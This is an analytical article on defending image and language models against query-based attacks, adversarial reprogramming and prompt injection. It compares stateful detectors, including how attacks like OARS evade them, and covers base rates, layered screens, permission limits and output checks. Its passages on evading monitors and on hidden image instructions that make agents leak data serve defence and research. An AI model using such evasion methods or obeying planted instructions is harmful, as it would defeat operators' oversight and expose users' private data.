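An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights has to learn from its answers, which usually means sending it thousands of slightly different images. Each image may get past a reviewer or a single-image detector. Stateful detection looks across queries for long series of near-copies of one picture, which harmless users rarely send.

### Why estimating gradients takes near-identical queries

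To estimate a gradient without the weights, an attacker repeatedly makes a small random change to an image x and checks how the model's scores respond. A common estimate averages q such trials and is proportional to

(1/q) · sum over j of [ L(x + μu_j) − L(x) ] / μ · u_j

where u_j is a random direction of length 1 and μ is the size of the step. If the loss falls from 2.300 to 2.298 in one direction and rises to 2.301 in another, the attacker changes the program mostly along the first. The steps have to be small because the slope at x says little about the loss further away. Each estimate takes q + 1 queries for every image, and the attacker needs many estimates.

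*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) shows how unusual such queries are. For 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the average L2 distance to the 50 most similar images in the set is more than 5. In a standard gradient-estimating attack, the corresponding distance between queries was 0.032, about 160 times smaller.

A reprogramming attacker who can only query a model loses little accuracy compared with one who has its weights. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng and colleagues made three ImageNet networks grade diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and identify types of skin lesion. The medical image sat inside a visible frame, and six ImageNet labels stood for each answer. Programs made through queries alone were 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points less accurate than programs made with the weights when the training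 sets were largest, and 1.0 to 5.8 points less accurate when they were smallest. The attack uses the model's confidence scores, so it would be harder against a service that returns only the top label.

### Comparing each query with its nearest neighbours

Chen and colleagues designed their detector for adversarial examples, and Zheng and colleagues applied it to reprogramming. For each account, it works as follows:

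1. A neural network G, the similarity encoder, turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. Its developers train it to give similar pictures similar lists.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries whose lists are closest to that of the new query x, and averages the distances: d(x) = (1/50) · sum of ‖G(x) − G(x_i)‖₂.
3. If d(x) is below a threshold, the detector flags the query. The operator closes the account and clears its stored queries.

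The encoder is necessary because turning or shifting a picture slightly can greatly change the distance between pixel values. To set the threshold, the operator runs harmless images through the detector in random order and chooses the value at which the detector flags 0.1% of them. Zheng and colleagues used ImageNet photographs for this.

The detector forces an attacker to open a new account after each detection, but it doesn't prevent the attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, two standard attacks set off 288 and 6,377 detections on average before they produced one adversarial example. The researchers then tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query. The most effective version, which used a neural network trained for the purpose, succeeded 76% of the time and still set off 97 detections.

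### Results for reprogramming

The table shows results for two target networks. In the middle columns, the attacker made the whole program by querying the target. In the last two columns, the attacker first made the program on the other network, whose weights they had, and then adjusted it with a few queries to the target. The percentage after each detection count is the share of possible detections that the detector made.

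| Task and target | Accuracy, target only | Detections, target only | Accuracy, surrogate first | Detections, surrogate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, AlexNet | 79.25% | 2,266 (86%) | 79.96% | 208 (74%) |
| Retina, ResNet50 | 78.17% | 2,237 (85%) | 77.64% | 193 (68%) |
| Skin, AlexNet | 79.72% | 980 (97%) | 78.71% | 78 (85%) |
| Skin, ResNet50 | 79.11% | 973 (96%) | 75.86% | 73 (80%) |

In the first row, the attacker sent AlexNet 134,400 queries. The detector must store 50 queries before it can flag one, and it empties its store after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 2,635 in total. It flagged 2,266, which is 86% of that maximum but only 1.7% of all queries.

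Across all of Zheng and colleagues' settings, the detector made 83% to 86% of possible detections on retinal images and 91% to 97% on skin lesions. When the attacker used a surrogate, it made 68% to 89%. The surrogate helps the attacker more than this drop suggests. For AlexNet and retinal images, the rate fell by only 12 points, but detections fell from 2,266 to 208 because the attacker sent far fewer queries. If the attacker loses an account with every detection and each account costs a dollar, the price of the program drops from $2,266 to $208, with no loss of accuracy. For skin lesions, the price with a surrogate is less than $80.

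Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed unlimited storage and did not test an adaptive attacker. Their totals may also cover only part of the attack. The 134,400 queries equal 56 for each of the 2,400 test images, but the paper describes an attacker who goes through 3,000 training images ten times, which would take 1.68 million queries at the same rate. If the table counts only one round of gradient estimation, a full attack from scratch would set off many more detections.

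### Similar queries and similar subjects

The detector also seems to have reacted to more than the small steps of gradient estimation. In the surrogate experiments with the fewest queries, the attacker sent six queries for each medical image. A detection involves 51 queries, so these must have come from at least nine different images. The encoder evidently placed different retinal photographs close together when they were set inside the same frame.

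This could help catch an attacker who uses a finished program on many similar pictures. But a clinic that legitimately uploads hundreds of retinal photographs might set off the same alarm. The 0.1% false positive rate applies to a random mixture of ImageNet photographs, while real customers often send many pictures of one subject. The encoder was also fairly crude, correctly judging whether two ImageNet photographs belonged to the same category only about 63% of the time.

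### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that an attacker can open as many accounts as they like. They found that Chen's detector flagged fewer than 2% of such an attacker's queries, and that 78% to 100% of attacks eventually succeeded. The share is low mostly because the detector clears its store after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%.

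Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects every query that it flags. It reduces an image to a fingerprint in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values to multiples of 50, so that small changes often disappear.
2. It arranges the rounded values in one long row and takes every stretch of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet.
3. It turns each stretch into a code with a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The input includes a secret random number, so an attacker can't compute the codes.
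4. It sorts the codes by size and keeps 50 of them from one end of the list.

Blacklight flags a new query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 codes with an earlier query's. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 stretches, and changing one value affects at most 20 of them. On average, that replaces about 0.33 codes in the fingerprint.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks that try to force a particular wrong label. On ImageNet, it flagged 95% to 99.9% of the attack queries. It first raised an alarm after 2 to 7 queries for four of the attacks and after 48 for the fifth. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

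### Harmless images that look alike

Those test images were all different photographs, whereas a fixed camera sends one nearly identical picture after another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested detectors set up for each of two networks on 100 harmless series of camera stills. With its standard settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 series for one network and 96 for the other. When tuned for accuracy, it flagged none of the harmless series, but then caught only 53 of 100 attacks for one network and 41 of 100 for the other.

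*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) treats this conflict as fundamental to such defences, because a threshold loose enough to catch attack queries that are less alike also flags more harmless ones. Lee, Fang and Chang try to get around it by collecting groups of at least 15 loosely similar queries, then tracking the model's confidence in one label through each group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift, while in their camera stills it varied without a pattern. A statistical test for dependence between successive values separates the two.

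This method flagged all 100 attacks and no harmless series for either network. In a mixed stream of ImageNet queries, up to 9% of the queries it flagged were harmless, compared with up to 49% for standard Blacklight. The paper calls this share a false positive rate, though that term usually means the share of harmless queries that are flagged. The method may do worse on other footage. For example, if a car drives towards a camera, a model's confidence in "car" may rise steadily from frame to frame without an attacker.

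### Attackers who learn from rejections

The Blacklight paper also tested the system against attackers who adapted to it by adding noise, shifting the images or taking larger steps, and concluded that it was highly robust. A 2023 attack called OARS was more effective. It uses the detector's rejections to learn how different two queries must be to pass, and adjusts its search accordingly.

Later measurements of OARS's success vary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Query Provenance Analysis* that it succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, another detector based on hashes. Lee, Fang and Chang found that OARS never succeeded against Blacklight on 20 CIFAR-10 pictures but succeeded on 35% or 55% of 20 ImageNet pictures, depending on the underlying attack. They also found a way to evade Blacklight that needs much less trial and error. OARS never succeeded within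 50,000 queries against the similarity check in their own method.

Newer detectors analyze the structure of the whole series. *Query Provenance Analysis* links each query to the most similar earlier ones. An attacker tries many variations around one image, moves a step and tries again, so the linked queries form a tree. Harmless queries form scattered groups. According to the paper, this method lowered the success rate of OARS to 4%, with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

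Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examine how the changes from one query to the next relate to each other. Suppose an attacker sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the u's are random changes of equal length. In an image with thousands of numbers, such changes are almost exactly perpendicular. The two differences between successive queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Their dot product is −‖u‖² and each has length √2 · ‖u‖, so the cosine of the angle between them is

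−‖u‖² / (√2‖u‖ · √2‖u‖) = −0.5

The image x cancels out, so its content doesn't matter. For one well-known attack, which uses 96% of its queries to estimate gradients, the cosines did cluster at −0.5, and also at 1 and −1. For unrelated photographs, they were widely scattered. A small neural network given the last 256 cosines detected six attacks at rates of 99.4% to 100%.

Black-box reprogramming also adds random changes to one image at a time, so it should leave a similar trace, but there are no published tests of these newer detectors against it. The cosines depend on the order of the queries, so an operator would probably have to separate different users' traffic before calculating them.

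Researchers have begun to use the same ideas for text. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for people who repeatedly rephrase a question to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. The detector scores groups of similar queries and looks for groups that stand out from the current traffic. A fixed threshold is hard to set because the scores depend on how many queries a service receives and how similar they normally are. Image services face a similar problem, since a threshold chosen for holiday photographs is unlikely to suit security camera footage.

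### Recognising a finished, hidden program

Zheng and colleagues counted the queries used to estimate gradients, so their results don't measure how well a detector recognises the use of a finished program. Their programs were also visible frames. In the experiments with hidden programs, the attacker had the model's weights, so didn't need queries to estimate gradients.

Such an attacker still has to send one image for every digit they want the network to read. In the 2018 design, these images differ in only a few hundred pixels, so the queries should be near-duplicates of each other. This is an inference from the design, and nobody appears to have tested it.

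A rough calculation for Blacklight supports the inference. Suppose that two submissions differ by 10 levels in each of the 600 colour values of 200 pixels. Blacklight rounds colour values to steps of 50, so about one in five of these values, or 120, still differ after rounding. Each affects at most 50 of the image's roughly 268,000 stretches, so at most 6,000 stretches change, or about 2%. The two fingerprints would share about 49 of their 50 codes, far above Blacklight's limit of 25.

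Neekhara and colleagues also reuse one photograph to hide their programs, but changing the text can change pixel values by up to 51 levels over much of the image. Few stretches of 50 values would stay the same, so Blacklight might find no resemblance. A similarity encoder might do better if it recognised the underlying photograph.

An attacker could avoid repetition by making a separate program for each of many photographs. This would take much more computation, so it wouldn't help an attacker who wants to steal computing power. The extra computation would matter less to someone who needs only a few forbidden answers.

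### Storage and privacy

Storing complete images and comparing new queries with them would be expensive and slow. Li, Shan and colleagues estimate that comparing one ImageNet picture with a million stored pictures would take 23 minutes on a server. A Blacklight fingerprint is about 1,600 bytes, so a million fingerprints need less than 2 gigabytes. Blacklight can search 100,000 of them in a few milliseconds. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who used Google's image service at its maximum rate for 100 hours would send 10.8 million queries. Encoded versions of those queries would need 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month at 2019 prices.

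Storing queries for longer slows down an attacker who stops after each detection and waits for the store to empty. The attack then takes roughly the number of detections multiplied by the storage time. The attack that set off 97 detections would take more than a year if the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, but only about 40 days if the operator keeps them for 10. With Blacklight and a daily reset, the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would take about three years.

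Privacy is a reason to delete the records sooner. Chen and colleagues warn that storing users' images for longer than necessary is risky. Encoded lists and fingerprints reduce this risk because they aren't viewable pictures, but an operator who has the secret number used in Blacklight's fingerprints can still fingerprint a known picture and check whether anyone has uploaded it. Comparing queries across accounts catches attackers who switch accounts, but the operator must then search everyone's uploads together.

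### A single image sent to an agent

A hidden instruction for an agent may arrive in a single image. Aichberger and colleagues made their malicious patches on open models, so there is no series of trial queries to detect when an agent later encounters one. Chen and colleagues state that their method can't detect attacks that need no queries, and propose combining it with adversarial training against transferred examples. An attacker who writes a faint instruction in a picture may not need trial queries either.

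Stateful detection could still catch an attacker who refines an image by repeatedly testing it on the operator's own model. It might also detect a patch that reached thousands of agents using the same service, but popular advertisements and photographs spread in the same way. Agents also take repeated screenshots of a screen that may barely change. These resemble the camera stills that Blacklight flagged almost every time, so an operator would need a way to exempt them. If people run an open model on their own computers, no operator receives queries from multiple users, and each computer may process the malicious image only once.

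## How screening performs at scale, and the safeguards behind it

A large service receives far more harmless images than hostile ones, so even a detector that is rarely wrong can produce more false alarms than the service's staff can check. The operator also has to plan for the attacks that the detector misses.

### False alarms and the base rate

A service might receive 10 million images a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of hostile images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would find 9 or 10 of the attacks, but it would also flag about 100,000 harmless images. Only about one flagged image in 10,500 would be hostile. Reviewing the false alarms at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, or a day's work for 35 people.

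The general formula is

share of flagged images that are hostile = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of all images that are hostile (the base rate), T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. When hostile images are very rare, this is close to pT/F.

Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% cuts false alarms to 10,000 and review time from 278 hours to about 28. About one flagged image in 1,050 is then hostile. Raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% instead would find one more attack every two days and leave review time at 278 hours. The operator therefore has to lower the false positive rate. For half of the flagged images to be hostile, that rate would have to be about one in a million.

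The operator can lower the false positive rate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. If the scores of clean and hostile images follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate has a d′ of 3.97. The same detector catches 81% of attacks when the false positive rate is lowered to 0.1%, and 22% when it is lowered to one in a million. The best published result for the response-profile detector was reported at a 5% false positive rate, which would mean 500,000 false alarms a day.

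Human reviewers would probably reduce the number of attacks found even further, since people often miss targets they rarely see. An operator can save reviewers' time by rejecting every flagged image, but at a 1% false positive rate, someone who uploads 100 harmless images a month would have an average of one rejected.

Rejecting an image can keep an agent from finishing its task even when the detector is right. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, an agent behind PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, because the discarded documents also contained information it needed. The test used text and a small model, but an image screen that discards a suspicious invoice also discards any information the agent needs from it.

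Some operators may do better to send flagged images to a slower automatic treatment such as DiffPure, which added about 11.7 seconds to each input in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. At that speed, purifying all 10 million images would take about 32,000 hours of processing, while purifying only the 100,000 flagged ones would take 324 hours.

The base rate in this example is invented, and an operator can't easily measure the real one, because it learns only of the attacks that someone detects. With 1,000 hostile images a day instead of 10, about one flagged image in 106 would be hostile. Reviewers would find many more attacks for about the same workload.

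### Combining two screens

An operator with two detectors can flag an image when either detector does, which catches more attacks, or only when both do, which raises fewer false alarms. Either rule helps less when the detectors make their mistakes on the same images.

If both detectors perform like the one above and their errors are independent, both will miss an attack only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and both will flag a harmless image only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. An operator who requires both detectors to flag an image would get 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100,000 and still catch about 90% of attacks.

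If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that two detectors with the same error rate m are both wrong about an image is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

| Correlation of errors | Attacks that both miss | Harmless images that both flag | False alarms a day if both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.31% | 31,000 |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 100,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 between the two detectors' errors produces about thirty times as many false alarms as independent errors would. At a correlation of 1, the second detector adds nothing.

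Screens for images often share weaknesses. Busy texture hides a perturbation from both human reviewers and statistical checks on the pixels. An instruction written in the image gets past every screen that checks only for optimised noise, however many the operator installs. An attacker who knows the defences will also search for images that defeat all of them at once, so screens whose errors were independent on ordinary attacks may make strongly correlated errors on these images.

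The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that detectors built from language models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. It also points out that researchers can attack images and text together, so a defence that covers only one of them is unlikely to be robust.

A fixed adversarial program is probably an extreme case of correlated detection errors. The images carrying Elsayed and colleagues' hidden program differ from one another in only a few hundred pixels, so a single-image detector would probably flag nearly all of them or nearly none. Sending a thousand such images would not give the detector a thousand independent chances to catch the program. A stateful detector compares the images with one another, so its errors should be less correlated with those of a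 single-image detector.

### Measurements of combined defences

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives figures for two kinds of safeguard. Probes inspect web pages, files and other incoming material before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier also blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of test scenarios with at least one successful attack. Both models used extended reasoning.

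| Setting and model | No added safeguards | With safeguards | Safeguards used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | Probes and classifier |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | Probes and classifier |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | Probes |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | Probes |
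| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | Probes |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) | Probes |

The attacker had 10 attempts at each browser scenario and 200 at each of the others. In the browser tests, the attacks reached the model through screenshots or the text of web pages. Anthropic doesn't report a success rate for images alone, and it doesn't identify any of the attacks as faint perturbations.

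Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. The browser test results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they include no figures for either safeguard alone. For Opus 4.8, the two together cut successful attempts by a factor of about 400. To achieve that, two equally good, independent layers would each have to let through only one attack in 20. In the other two settings, the probes alone reduced attack success rates against the model by a factor of only about 1.4 to 4. Unless the probes work much better in a browser, the classifier probably accounts for most of the improvement there.

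Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but a test that small can't rule out a success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. The card also doesn't report whether the attackers could refine their attacks against auto mode itself.

The computer-use results show why an average attack success rate can mislead. Without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in a single scenario. The probes roughly halved that number, but an attacker who could keep trying could still succeed in that scenario.

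The older Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after only ten. Attacks evidently succeed after far fewer attempts in some situations than in others.

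Safeguards also differ in quality. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without added safeguards, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Newer models are still vulnerable in graphical interfaces. Most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on one benchmark was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated, so resistance to hidden instructions doesn't imply resistance to misuse by the user.

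Comparisons with other companies are difficult because they publish different test results. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, while OpenAI, in its card for GPT-5.5, reported tests in one, using known attacks against connections to other services. VentureBeat found no published injection figures from Google for Gemini 3.

### Treating image content as untrusted

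David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that developers should plan for some attacks to succeed in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. David C doesn't discuss images, but vision-language models don't separate images from instructions either.

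Developers can still tell a model which parts of its input are data. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists alongside a detector and stricter system prompts. For images, a developer could instruct the model to report any text in a picture but never follow it. This rule is easy to add and may stop simple written instructions. It can't guarantee protection, because the model may ignore it and a perturbation may steer the model without any text.

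A stronger design denies the model that reads the image access to anything it could misuse. NIST suggests using several models with different permissions, or giving a model access to untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. For example, one model without any tools could read an invoice and return only an amount, a date and an account number, which ordinary software checks before a second model receives them. A hidden instruction might still falsify the amount, but it couldn't make the second model email the user's calendar to a stranger. The design needs more computation, and it prevents the agent from following legitimate instructions in images, such as directions on a form for where to send it.

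PYMNTS also mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information-flow control. Such a system tracks which data came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules about what that data may influence. The rules hold even when an attack fools the model, but someone has to write them, and overly strict rules block useful work.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Restricting a model's permissions limits the damage from an attack that goes undetected. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between two developers that when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that opens a stranger's picture would lose access to private files and to the tools for sending email. Anthropic describes prompt injection as especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user.

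If an agent can spend up to $5,000 without approval, lowering the limit to $100 cuts the maximum loss from a successful attack by a factor of fifty. A screen would have to stop 98% of attacks to reduce the expected loss as much. The lower limit also works against new kinds of attack, but it prevents the agent from making large legitimate purchases by itself. In DeepKeep's InkJect scenario, a coding assistant that could only propose changes to the login system would have needed a developer's approval to add a new administrator account, though the developer might not have noticed the account.

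Requiring the user to confirm an action lets an agent keep a permission but gives the user the final decision. This could have stopped the Gemini tool from sending calendar data in Trail of Bits' demonstration. Ordinary software should write the confirmation message from the details of the action, including the recipient and the data or amount, because a hijacked model might describe the action as harmless.

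Confirmation requests take up users' attention, and the base rate of attacks matters here too. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 100,000 results from an attack, its user will see a hostile request about once in 14 years. By then the user will probably be approving everything without reading it. Asking only about actions that could do serious damage or are hard to undo makes each request more likely to get proper attention.

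Limiting a model's permissions and asking users to confirm its actions don't help against an attack that only changes the model's answer. If a hidden instruction makes a model describe a falling share price optimistically, the model has used no tool and the user has no action to approve.

### Checking outputs and actions

A check on the model's output can catch an attack without examining the image. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security advice for software developers, describes an attack in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* in which an instruction hidden in an image leads to unauthorised actions or the disclosure of sensitive information. It recommends several countermeasures. According to a summary by Auth0, a company that sells login software, the first two are to tell the model its role and limits, and to define output formats and check that answers follow them. If a service expects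 only a number between 1 and 10, a short program can reject an answer that contains a link or a command. But the program can't detect that an 8 should have been a 3, and many useful answers have no fixed format to check.

Actions are often easier to judge than images, because a check can compare them with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of a web page, for example, the agent has no reason to change a password. Help Net Security describes PIPETTE, a system that trains agents to check before each action whether it serves what the user asked for. On a public set of text-based agent tasks, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against two small models trained this way. Without attacks, one of the models completed 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before the training. Attackers who rewrote their instructions about 250 times still succeeded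 in up to 10% of 40 difficult cases.

Checking actions also reduces false alarms if only a few images lead to consequential actions. If the 10 million images a day led to 100,000 payments, emails or file changes, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly stop 100 of them. Reviewing those would take about 17 minutes, compared with 28 hours for the false alarms from an image detector with the same rate. Checking actions would add some delay to each one, and it wouldn't catch an attacker who only wants to mislead the user.

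### When the attacker is the customer

These safeguards do little to stop an attacker from using adversarial reprogramming to steal computing power, because the model takes no unauthorised action and a confirmation request would go to the attacker.

A service can instead make its answers less useful for other tasks. NIST proposes limiting the number of queries, vetting users and withholding detailed outputs such as probabilities. It intends these measures for attackers who type malicious prompts, not specifically for reprogramming. Withholding probabilities would not stop finished programs like those of Neekhara and colleagues, which need only the top label.

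Offering fewer labels limits how much an attacker can learn from each query. One label out of 1,000 can carry about 10 bits of information, and one out of 10 about 3.3, though ten labels are still enough to read handwritten digits. A shop's chatbot could refuse questions unrelated to shopping. This would restrict an attacker's choice of tasks but also turn away some customers with unusual requests.

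Rate limits slow large-scale theft of computation. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account per day, a single account would need more than four months to make the 134,400 queries that Zheng and colleagues counted for one program. An attacker with a finished program would need 1,000 accounts to solve a million captchas in a day. Legitimate customers with many images, such as clinics, would need exemptions, and the limit would barely slow an attacker who wants only a few forbidden answers. Attackers also gain little by stealing a computation that they could run more cheaply themselves.

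### Higher costs for attackers or misplaced trust

Screening can be useful without being perfect. NIST makes a similar argument about testing models before release, which can make attacks harder than many attackers are able or willing to carry out. In Anthropic's coding tests, the probes raised the average number of attempts per successful attack on Opus 5 from about 180 to about 560. Those extra attempts give the operator more chances to notice the attacker. David C therefore advises operators to log inputs, outputs and tool use, because failed tool calls may reveal an attack while someone is still refining it.

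This argument is weaker when an attacker can prepare one image privately on an open model and send it to thousands of agents. Sending each extra copy takes almost no effort, so a screen that stops 99% of them may still let through enough to make the attack worthwhile.

Screening can also make a system less safe if it leads the operator to relax other controls. For the agent with a $100 spending limit, a screen that stops 95% of attacks cuts the expected loss by a factor of 20. If the operator then raises the limit to $5,000, each successful attack can cost 50 times as much, and the expected loss may be 2.5 times what it was before the screen.

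Published claims can be misleading. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, a result Anthropic achieved only with auto mode switched on. The same article notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A large number of test attacks can be equally misleading. In the research behind PIPETTE, a model trained on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool was hijacked in up to 19 of 40 difficult cases, compared with up to 11 for a model trained on 4,282 from another tool. The researchers suspect that many attacks in the larger collection were rewordings of the same few tricks.

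NIST slightly overstates the theoretical case against detection when it describes detecting adversarial examples as equivalent to robust classification, without the qualifications about distance and computing time in Tramèr's proof. But its practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. It calls detection a supplementary layer and advises designers to assume that prompt injection remains possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. David C similarly warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says a language model may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.
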